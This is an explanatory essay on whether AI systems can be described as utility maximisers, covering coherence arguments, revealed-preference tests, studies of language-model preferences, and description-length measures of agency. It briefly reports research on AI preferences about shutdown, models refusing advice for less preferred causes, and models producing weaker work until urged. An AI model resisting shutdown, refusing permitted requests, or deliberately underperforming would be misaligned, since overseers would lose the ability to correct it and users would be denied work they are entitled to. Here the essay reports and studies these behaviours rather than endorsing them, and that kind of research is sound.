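Let M be the claim that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function, and let b be a particular behaviour. Every behaviour satisfies M, so P(M given b) and P(M) are both 1. P(b given M) therefore equals P(b), which means that learning M doesn't change how likely any behaviour is.

Grace anticipates this and adds that coherence constrains behaviour *together with* the preferences and beliefs that produce it. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to $7 a week to get morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend.

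From outside, the program's behaviour is coherent, since it might prefer that exact sequence of actions or like prolonging its conversation with the sales program. But suppose it has separate internal preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives both the program and its makers a reason to change it.

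Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a complicated sequence of trades for its own sake. Once it does, it will also waste less. Similarly, a company achieves little if three chief executives take turns running it and undo one another's plans.

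Suppose that 40 of 100 robots in the three-room building have competing drives towards B and C and shuttle between them, while the other 60 each head for a single room. If half of the shuttling robots resolve their conflict, 80 will each head for a single room. Every behaviour is still possible, but an observer should now expect less shuttling.

Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. After the debate, Grace wrote in an AI Impacts summary that Shah approved that it may often be too weak to matter. A system will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose a significant amount from it, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace remarks that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

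Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first appeared. Grace distinguished a system that *weakly has goals*, because some drive towards something at least sometimes affects its decisions, from one that *strongly has goals* and pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might push a system from weakly to strongly having goals, and Shah agreed that this argument makes sense. Shah doubted the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals", and Grace agreed that this pressure from coherence probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all.

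The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that both had left out something more basic. If maximising expected utility is defined only by behaviour, everything does it. If it also involves internal preferences, someone has to specify what they are in a real system. Grace comes closest to this in a footnote, suggesting that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour.

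Ngo compared utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but the theorems wouldn't explain what health is in a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about choosing between patients but thought that anyone designing an artificial liver to maximise its health points would go badly wrong.

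Ngo's objection seems right about AI systems in general, though it is weaker for simple machines. If a robot's program stores B and C as targets and alternates between them, anyone who reads the program can find the conflict, and a designer can remove it by deleting a target. Developers train a language model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it may not contain any stored targets like these. Anyone who claims that its preferences conflict first has to say what in the model would count as a preference.

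### What the word "maximises" can still exclude

The result defeats the claim that a system maximises *some* utility function, because that claim fits whatever the system does. It does not defeat the claim that a system maximises a *particular* one. For the robot's three steps from A, with doors that work, we can count how many of the 27 sequences fit each claim:

| Claim about the robot | Sequences that fit |
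|---|---|
| It maximises the number of steps that end in C | 1 |
| It maximises the function that gives 1 to B, A, A and 0 to the rest | 1 |
| It maximises the function that gives 1 for finishing in C and 0 otherwise | 9 |
| It maximises the function that gives 1 for having been in all three rooms and 0 otherwise | 12 |
| It maximises a function that gives every history the same value | 27 |
| It maximises some utility function | 27 |

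The odd-looking function that gives 1 only to B, A, A excludes 26 sequences, as many as the natural goal of spending time in C. So observation could refute the claim that a system maximises such a function, provided that someone names the function before the run. If the observer can choose the function afterwards, the claim rules out no behaviour.

A claim that behaviour maximises a particular function can also be false. The robot that sat idle in A before moving to C did not maximise its time in C, although its behaviour does maximise the function that assigns 1 to that exact run and 0 to every other run.

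## What makes utility maximisation a claim that choices can refute

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, but only because the function may depend on the whole history. If a tester states beforehand what counts as an outcome, and allows only utility functions that depend only on outcomes, some behaviour no longer fits.

Suppose that utility may depend only on which room the robot is in. The robot can always stay put, but it circles from A to B to C and back to A. In A it could have stayed, and it went to B, so if it strictly prefers what it chooses, B has a higher utility than A. For the same reason C has a higher utility than B, and A has a higher utility than C:

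U(A) < U(B) < U(C) < U(A).

No number is smaller than itself, so no such function exists.

Even if the agent plans ahead, circling is optimal only if all three rooms have the same utility, as with rewards for each room. Every other policy is then optimal too.

A policy that depends only on the current room assigns one of three actions to each of three rooms, so there are 27 such policies. If the robot has a single favourite room, only three of them are optimal: going straight to A, to B or to C from anywhere and then staying. Watching what the robot does in each room could therefore refute the claim that it has a favourite. The result still depends on which outcome the tester chose as the basis for utility. If utility depended on how many doors the robot passes through, circling would be optimal and a robot that stayed in C would fail the test.

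### The conditions for expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem extends this to choices that involve chance. Preferences that violate any of its four conditions, called axioms, are inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

| Axiom | In plain words | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent | Having no preference between two prizes, even after one of them gets slightly better |
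| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring B to A, C to B and A to C |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, a gamble that almost certainly gives X and otherwise Z is better than Y, and one that almost certainly gives Z is worse than Y | Preferring two dollars to one, but refusing any risk of death, however tiny, for the extra dollar |
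| Independence | If X is better than Y, it stays better when the same chance of some third prize replaces part of each | The pair of choices described below |

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence. In a dollar version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

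Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million implies u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million implies the opposite, 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1). So two choices are enough to refute the claim that someone maximises the expected utility of money, whatever their utility function.

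### Afriat's test

Economists usually observe purchases rather than choices between gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces their tests of utility maximisation from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem and Hal Varian's 1982 testing procedures.

Suppose that on Monday an apple costs $1 and an orange $2, and a buyer spends $5 on one apple and two oranges. Two apples and one orange would have cost $4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the same buyer spends $5 on two apples and one orange, when one apple and two oranges would have cost $4.

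If more fruit is always better, no utility function explains both purchases. On Monday the buyer could have bought three apples and one orange for the same $5, which is more fruit than Tuesday's basket held. The buyer chose Monday's basket instead, so it must be at least as good as that option, and therefore better than Tuesday's basket. The same reasoning about Tuesday's purchase makes Tuesday's basket better than Monday's.

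One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, or if a chain of such choices connects them. Under the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a buyer never chooses a basket when one revealed preferred to it was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem is that any finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with quantity explains them all.

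The theorem also turns the test into a set of linear inequalities, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes as a constructive check. The tester looks for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day, roughly the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of days s and t

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

For the fruit buyer, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. Each basket would then need a lower utility than the other, so the inequalities have no solution.

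Real buyers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how badly a set of purchases fails the test. They count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and they lower e from 1 until the contradiction disappears. The fruit buyer's rejected baskets each cost 80% of the money spent, so the contradiction disappears just below e = 0.8, and the buyer's efficiency index is 0.8.

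Passing the test can be weak evidence of utility maximisation, because a buyer who chooses at random can pass too. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power as the probability that a random buyer fails it. Suppose a buyer spends $5 each day, can buy fractions of a fruit, and on Monday picks any number of apples from 0 to 5 with equal probability. On Tuesday the buyer picks the number of oranges in the same way. A contradiction requires fewer than 5/3 apples on Monday and fewer than 5/3 oranges on Tuesday, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. This buyer therefore passes eight times in nine despite having no preferences. If prices had stayed the same on Tuesday and only the budget had grown, no buyer could have failed.

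The economist Reinhard Selten suggested a score that corrects for this by taking the share of subjects whose behaviour fits a theory and subtracting the share of all possible behaviour that would fit. If 95% of real buyers passed the fruit test, the score would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. With enough days and varied prices, a random buyer might pass just 20% of the time, and the same 95% pass rate would score 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

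### Whether redescribing the outcomes removes every violation

A defender of utility maximisation can answer any of these refutations by describing the outcomes in more detail. Someone who loses the gamble in Allais's example gets nothing *after turning down a guaranteed million*, and may reasonably mind that more than just getting nothing.

The philosopher John Broome discusses a traveller called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. If there are three outcomes, these preferences form a cycle. Maurice could reply that staying at home is cowardly only if mountaineering was on offer, so it counts as two different outcomes. That makes four outcomes in total, and the cycle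 disappears.

The circling robot's defender can do the same by distinguishing "in B, having come from A" from "in B, having come from C". If such distinctions have no limit, outcomes become whole histories again and utility maximisation excludes no behaviour.

Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice is consistent. Someone who preferred Rome to home on even dates and home to Rome on odd ones, for no reason, would still be inconsistent, because the date could not be counted as part of the outcome. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but applying the test requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which a record of choices doesn't supply. Broome also notes that nobody could offer Maurice a choice between staying at home when mountaineering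 is on offer and staying at home when it isn't, since only one of these can be the case at a time. Some of the preferences in the finer description can therefore never show up in a choice.

It is even less clear what it would be rational for a robot to care about. A tester can instead ask the defender to state the finer outcomes before seeing any more behaviour. Suppose the defender says the robot wants to visit whichever room it has not seen for longest. If the robot goes from B to C to A, and someone then moves it back to C, the defender's claim predicts that it will go to B next. A robot that just follows the rule "from C, go to A" will go to A.

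### Whether a rational system must have complete preferences

Preferences can violate completeness, though people often take it for granted because anyone who faces a choice has to pick something. The philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will choose whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and because it violates completeness, no utility function represents the preferences of a chooser who has one.

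The usual argument against gaps in preferences is that they lead to losses. Suppose the undecided person has the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the person a dollar poorer.

Thornley replies that the person can make it a rule never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They have given up the egg and the dollar, so they keep the album. Following this rule never requires acting against a preference, as long as the person's strict preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming. So avoiding wasteful choices doesn't require complete preferences. Thornley has since proposed designing AI systems with gaps in their preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down.

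One response is that the rule makes the gap undetectable, because after the first swap the person treats the album as better than the egg alone, as someone with complete preferences might. This is true within a single series of offers, but a tester who starts afresh each time can still find the gap. The person may choose the album over the egg plus a dollar on one occasion, and the egg alone over the album on another. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences who made both choices would have to like the egg alone at least as much as the egg plus a dollar.

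The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different argument in 2023: a system with gaps in its preferences would often gain by closing them. Suppose a robot has two drives, either of which can veto a swap. It will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 3 to the first drive and −1 to the second, and the other is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. If each drive vetoes the offer that would make it worse off, both get 0. If the robot instead commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, each drive gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average. The robot then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the two drives' values.

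This argument seems right for a system that can foresee the offers it will receive and bind itself to an agreement. But it shows only that such a system has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. A system that cannot make such agreements could keep those gaps without ever choosing wastefully.

### What language models choose

Researchers can put far more choices to a language model than to a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and converted the answers into probabilities. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

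P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Three outcomes make three pairs, and choosing one outcome from each pair gives eight possible sets of answers. Two of these are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Coin tosses would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest language models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models' choices also fitted the utilities better, and their utility for a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense.

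Consistency alone is weak evidence of values, since a program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle of preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ruled out alphabetical order as the explanation for the five models they tested. The models could sort a list alphabetically when asked, but that order was unrelated to their order of preference.

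Forced choices are harder to interpret when a model has no preference. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a way to express indifference, and treating it as a 50–50 split improved the fit of their utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) would count it as a bias, because an unbiased model that was indifferent would give each label half the probability. A preferential gap, in which the model has no preference and a slightly better offer doesn't create one, would produce the same answers, since $1,000 and $10,000 are both far from $3,000. Offering $3,050 would be more informative, because an indifferent model should then take the money.

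*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same countries but let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, and GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison. When the option was removed, GPT-4o ranked the countries again. Mazeika and colleagues had found that their utilities barely changed when they varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, or added long passages of unrelated software text, but none of these checks gave the models a neutral option.

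Valuing everyone equally is a consistent preference, so GPT-4o's neutral answers don't make it incoherent, but they do suggest that its forced answers may partly reflect how it breaks ties. Tie-breaking could produce a rate of ten to one because of how Mazeika and colleagues calculated the rate. For each country they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in b gives a rate of ten. So a small bias can produce a large exchange rate if the model's answers depend only weakly on how many people are saved, though that would itself be strange in a model that cares about lives.

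### Several rankings, or none

Two studies from late 2026 challenge the idea that a single utility function explains a language model's answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

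The statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more often than random noise around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

This rejects rankings in which every item has the same amount of noise, but *Utility Engineering* lets the amount differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the first two hardly vary while the third has a standard deviation of 4. The outcome with mean 2 then beats the one with mean 1 almost always, but beats the one with mean 0 only 69% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the means are consistent. A cycle like the one about the athlete is much stronger evidence, because no choice of means and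 variances can produce it.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws one for each answer. This can produce cycles. If a model uses the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY equally often, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. On the moral dilemmas, the number of rankings needed to explain a model's choices, weighted by how often the model used each one, ranged from 1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

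However, the same method found 4.9 rankings in another model's answers about which of two American cities has more people. That question has a correct answer, so those rankings must be different patterns of error. Some of the rankings in the moral dilemmas may also be patterns of error, and the fit alone cannot distinguish these from competing values.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the sizes of preferences as well as their order. They described a user to six models and asked for the most that user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

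Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $200 for a hotel room listed at $150, and up to $260 for one listed at $180. The user would gain $50 from the first room and $80 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model is asked directly for that increase and answers $10, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies that did not average out over repeated questioning, especially between these two kinds of question. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't refute the claim that they have consistent preferences of their own. But the results show that a model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another, which expected utility depends on.

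Purchase tests on language models have similar problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a budget in a conversation.

### From answers to actions

An observer can use a system's consistent answers to predict more of its answers. To show that the system pursues a goal, the observer would also have to predict, from the system's ranking of outcomes, what it does to bring about those it ranks highly.

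Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions remove the fixed list of answers, but they still test only stated choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared choice questions with play in strategic games. Every model seemed to give the environment a lot of weight when answering questions, and substantially less when its moves in a game affected the environment.

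Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five models to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. Two measures of the models' preferences correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The preferences also predicted which entity a model would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models refused to give advice more often when the entities ranked lower in their preferences.

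The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on tasks that required tools and several steps, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

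Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test. They fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

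An expected utility maximiser could behave like this if it had no preference for less effort. Most of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, so it would do its best for both high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. But urging the models to try harder improved their work, which couldn't have happened if they were already doing their best. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, although they did respond to what it would fund in another version of the test. In that version, the sponsor would fund something harmful, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome at stake. Training against helping with harmful projects could produce that drop even if the models didn't weigh outcomes.

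## When a goal is the shorter description of behaviour

A language model's ranking of outcomes does not always predict how well it works towards them. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. Later researchers turned a version of this view into a calculation, in which a system counts as an agent when naming a goal describes its behaviour more briefly than stating the rules it follows.

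### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as designed, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

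Describing behaviour by its goal works well for chess programs. Most positions allow many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are any good, so an opponent who assumes the program is trying to win can ignore the rest.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict what a lectern will do. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Giving a twitching robot a utility function that rewards exactly its own twitches fits a goal to known behaviour in the same way.

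Dennett argues that anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. His account still seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people particle by particle, without considering what anyone wants. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless others that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

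Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, suggests a way to measure this. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, where each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes far fewer, but the sender must also list any dots that are the wrong colour. Each exception takes about ten bits, enough to pick out one dot in 900. Twenty wrong dots would add about 200 bits, and the description would still be much shorter than sending every dot. With a hundred wrong dots, the exceptions alone would take about 1,000 bits, so this method would save nothing.

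Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. On this view, beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, even if people act on them imperfectly, just as a pattern of bars in an image can still be there when some of the dots are wrong.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

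*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the length of a description of behaviour in terms of a mechanism with the length of one in terms of a goal. It illustrates this comparison with three of Dennett's examples.

A falling stone follows a parabola. If we say it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path, so it's easier to use Newton's laws directly.

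A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Dennett points out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is generous to say it has even a belief about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and we could attribute more specific beliefs to it.

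The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The network picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system that only reacts can still be easier to describe by its goal.

However, the goal only narrows the network's choice to good moves, while the numbers determine its exact move in every position. A fair comparison of the two descriptions has to count this missing detail against the goal, and Orseau and colleagues do this with probabilities.

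### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that gives the probability of each action from the observations and actions so far. An *agent* is a goal combined with nearly optimal action towards it. The observer doesn't know which device or which goal might be at work, and so averages over all of them:

M_d(history) = Σ w_d × P(actions given device d)

M_g(history) = Σ w_u × P(actions given goal u)

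The weights w in each sum add up to 1 and express how plausible each device or goal is before any observation. If the observer starts by thinking "agent" and "device" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This is also a comparison of description lengths. The best code for messages with known probabilities uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a history with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Orseau and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods, which are the same quantity in natural logarithms. Each unit equals about 1.44 bits. Lower scores mean shorter descriptions, and a difference of d between two scores means odds of eᵈ to 1.

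Their experiments use a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. At each step the system moves up, down, left or right. The four balloons are the only goals on the list. Under the agent model, the system makes a wrong move with some probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1.

Suppose the system takes 20 steps to reach a balloon, and only one move is best at each step. If it makes the best move every time, averaging over ε gives a probability of 1/21. Multiplying by 1/4 for the choice of balloon gives 1/84, or a score of 4.4. An observer who guessed each move at random would score 20 × ln 4 = 27.7.

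A device in the grid reacts to two facts, its last move and what is in front of it. There are four possible moves and six kinds of square, so a full table of reactions has 24 entries, and there are 4²⁴, about 280 trillion, such tables. Only the entries that the system uses add to its score, and they add less with repeated use. A reaction adds 1.39 the first time it occurs, the same as a guess among four moves. If the system always reacts in the same way, the reaction adds 0.92 the second time and only 0.26 the tenth. A 25-step loop that used four reactions would score about 18.1, close to the 18.01 that Orseau and colleagues report for a system running in circles.

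### Why a made-to-measure goal saves nothing

This accounting removes the advantage of the utility function that gives 1 to exactly what a system did and 0 to everything else. If the robot in the three-room building makes ten moves, with three choices each time, listing them takes 10 × log₂ 3, or about 15.8 bits. A utility function that rewards only that history has to contain the same list, so it also takes about 15.8 bits, plus a little more for the instruction to maximise it. After 100 moves, both descriptions take about 158 bits.

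By contrast, "be in room C" takes about 1.6 bits however long the run lasts, because it only has to pick one room out of three. Dennett makes a similar point about a sender who gives each picture a name and transmits only the name. If the sender needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, the names are on average no shorter than the pictures, even though the method looks very efficient for six pictures.

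Naming the goal must also be shorter than stating a general rule, which can itself be much shorter than a list of moves. In the three-room building, such a rule could be a table with one move for each room. The table takes 4.8 bits, so naming the goal saves only about three bits. The saving grows with the number of situations. In a maze of 100 rooms with four possible moves in each, the table takes 200 bits, while naming a target room takes 6.6. This assumes the observer already has a map and a way to calculate routes.

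### What the grid-world runs show

The table gives the scores Orseau and colleagues report for five runs and the odds that follow from them. The run in which the system changes goals appears twice.

| Behaviour | Score as device | Score as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
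| Reaches the blue balloon inefficiently | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changes goals, in a model without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | about a trillion to 1 for device |
| Changes goals, in a model with switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The inefficient system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when the shortest path was 36, but the odds that it is an agent are much higher than for the system that went straight to its target. This makes sense if the odds measure confidence that a system is an agent, rather than how strongly or how well it pursued its goal. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system without that goal would be unlikely to get there.

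Another limit is that the calculation allows only two answers, agent or device. In the random run, guessing each of the 100 moves with probability ¼ would score 138.6, which is better than either description, so neither captures a pattern. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a later measure, avoids this problem by comparing goals with random choice. The circling run is clearer because the device description does far better than guessing, which would score 34.7, while the agent description does worse.

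A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple reaction to walls is enough to explain its moves, though an onlooker might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls.

In the run where the goal changed, the system set off in one direction, turned back before reaching a balloon, and went to the green one. If a system is assumed to keep a single goal, much of this path counts as mistakes, and the system seems better explained as a device. The switching model lets the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which makes an agent the better explanation.

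That probability matters because, if changing goals added nothing to the description's length, almost any move could count as a step towards some balloon. At step 20, a change adds about 4.4, as much as guessing three moves. It therefore shortens the description overall only if the new goal explains more than three moves the observer would otherwise have to guess.

The result also depends on which goals the tester lists. The robot that circles through rooms A, B and C makes the best move for any one room only a third of the time, the same as chance. If the three rooms are the only possible goals, it counts as a device. If the tester adds "visit A, B and C in that order" and gives all four goals equal weight, naming the goal takes 2 bits and the table of moves takes 4.8, so the robot counts as an agent, with odds of about 7 to 1. The tester could prevent this by giving complicated goals less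 weight, but would then need a language in which to measure how complicated a goal is.

Another group of researchers tests individual interpretations of a system instead of comparing rival descriptions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's workings are consistent with rational beliefs and a stated goal. It applies the word "agent" to the pair of a system and a POMDP, a decision problem in which the system sees only part of its situation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) stays neutral on whether a true agent must meet further conditions, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that a system generally has many such interpretations. This approach can refute a particular interpretation, but unlike the work of Orseau and colleagues, it isn't meant to sort the world into agents and everything else.

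### How the choice of language affects the verdict

*Kolmogorov complexity* is a general measure of how complicated something is, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. An observer can give each device or goal a weight of 2^(−length), so that each extra bit halves its weight. Orseau and colleagues call this the optimal choice if we ignore the limits of computers. It's a version of Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

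The length of a description depends on the programming language. A language could have a single symbol for "visit A, B and C in order", which would make that goal's description as short as any other's. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but that amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages chosen. In ordinary prediction, this matters less as data accumulates, because the fixed amount becomes small relative to the data.

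The problem is harder to avoid here, because a program for a device can do anything a computer can, including planning. Such a program might consist of a map, a method for finding routes and the instruction "go to room C". Orseau and colleagues would call it a device, although its description contains a goal. If the planning method takes 300 bits, describing an agent in that setting as a device takes at most about 300 bits more than describing it as an agent, however large the maze. Conversely, one can turn any device into an agent by adding a short piece of code that rewards whatever the device does. The difference in length between the two descriptions is therefore limited in both directions, and the limits depend on the language in which they are written.

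Orseau and colleagues suggest the *speed prior* as a remedy. It also penalises a program for the time it takes to run, so a device that plans internally gets a lower weight for its calculations. But their agent descriptions aren't penalised for calculating the best action, and if only devices are penalised for computation, everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

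This handicap mostly affects goals tailored to fit the behaviour. It adds 10 bits to a simple 10-bit goal, but 1,000 bits to a goal that lists 1,000 bits of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues offer the handicap as an example and don't derive the factor of two. A different factor would move the line between agents and devices. The researchers accept that the probability is subjective and say it should reflect the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

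The method also has trouble with very simple behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a system with only a few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. The paper's own example of an agent is a mouse that goes left or right for cheese. If the mouse chooses once, "it went right" takes one bit, and so does picking "it wants what is on the right" from two possible goals. Watching for longer doesn't help if nothing changes, because "always go right" is still as short as any goal. Yet most people would say that a hungry mouse is after the cheese. The paper also objects that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent.

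An observer could make the mouse's behaviour richer by using a larger maze and moving the cheese around. "Go to the cheese" would then be a much shorter description than a table of routes. But this changes the experiment, and a system that only ever faces one simple choice might still be pursuing a goal.

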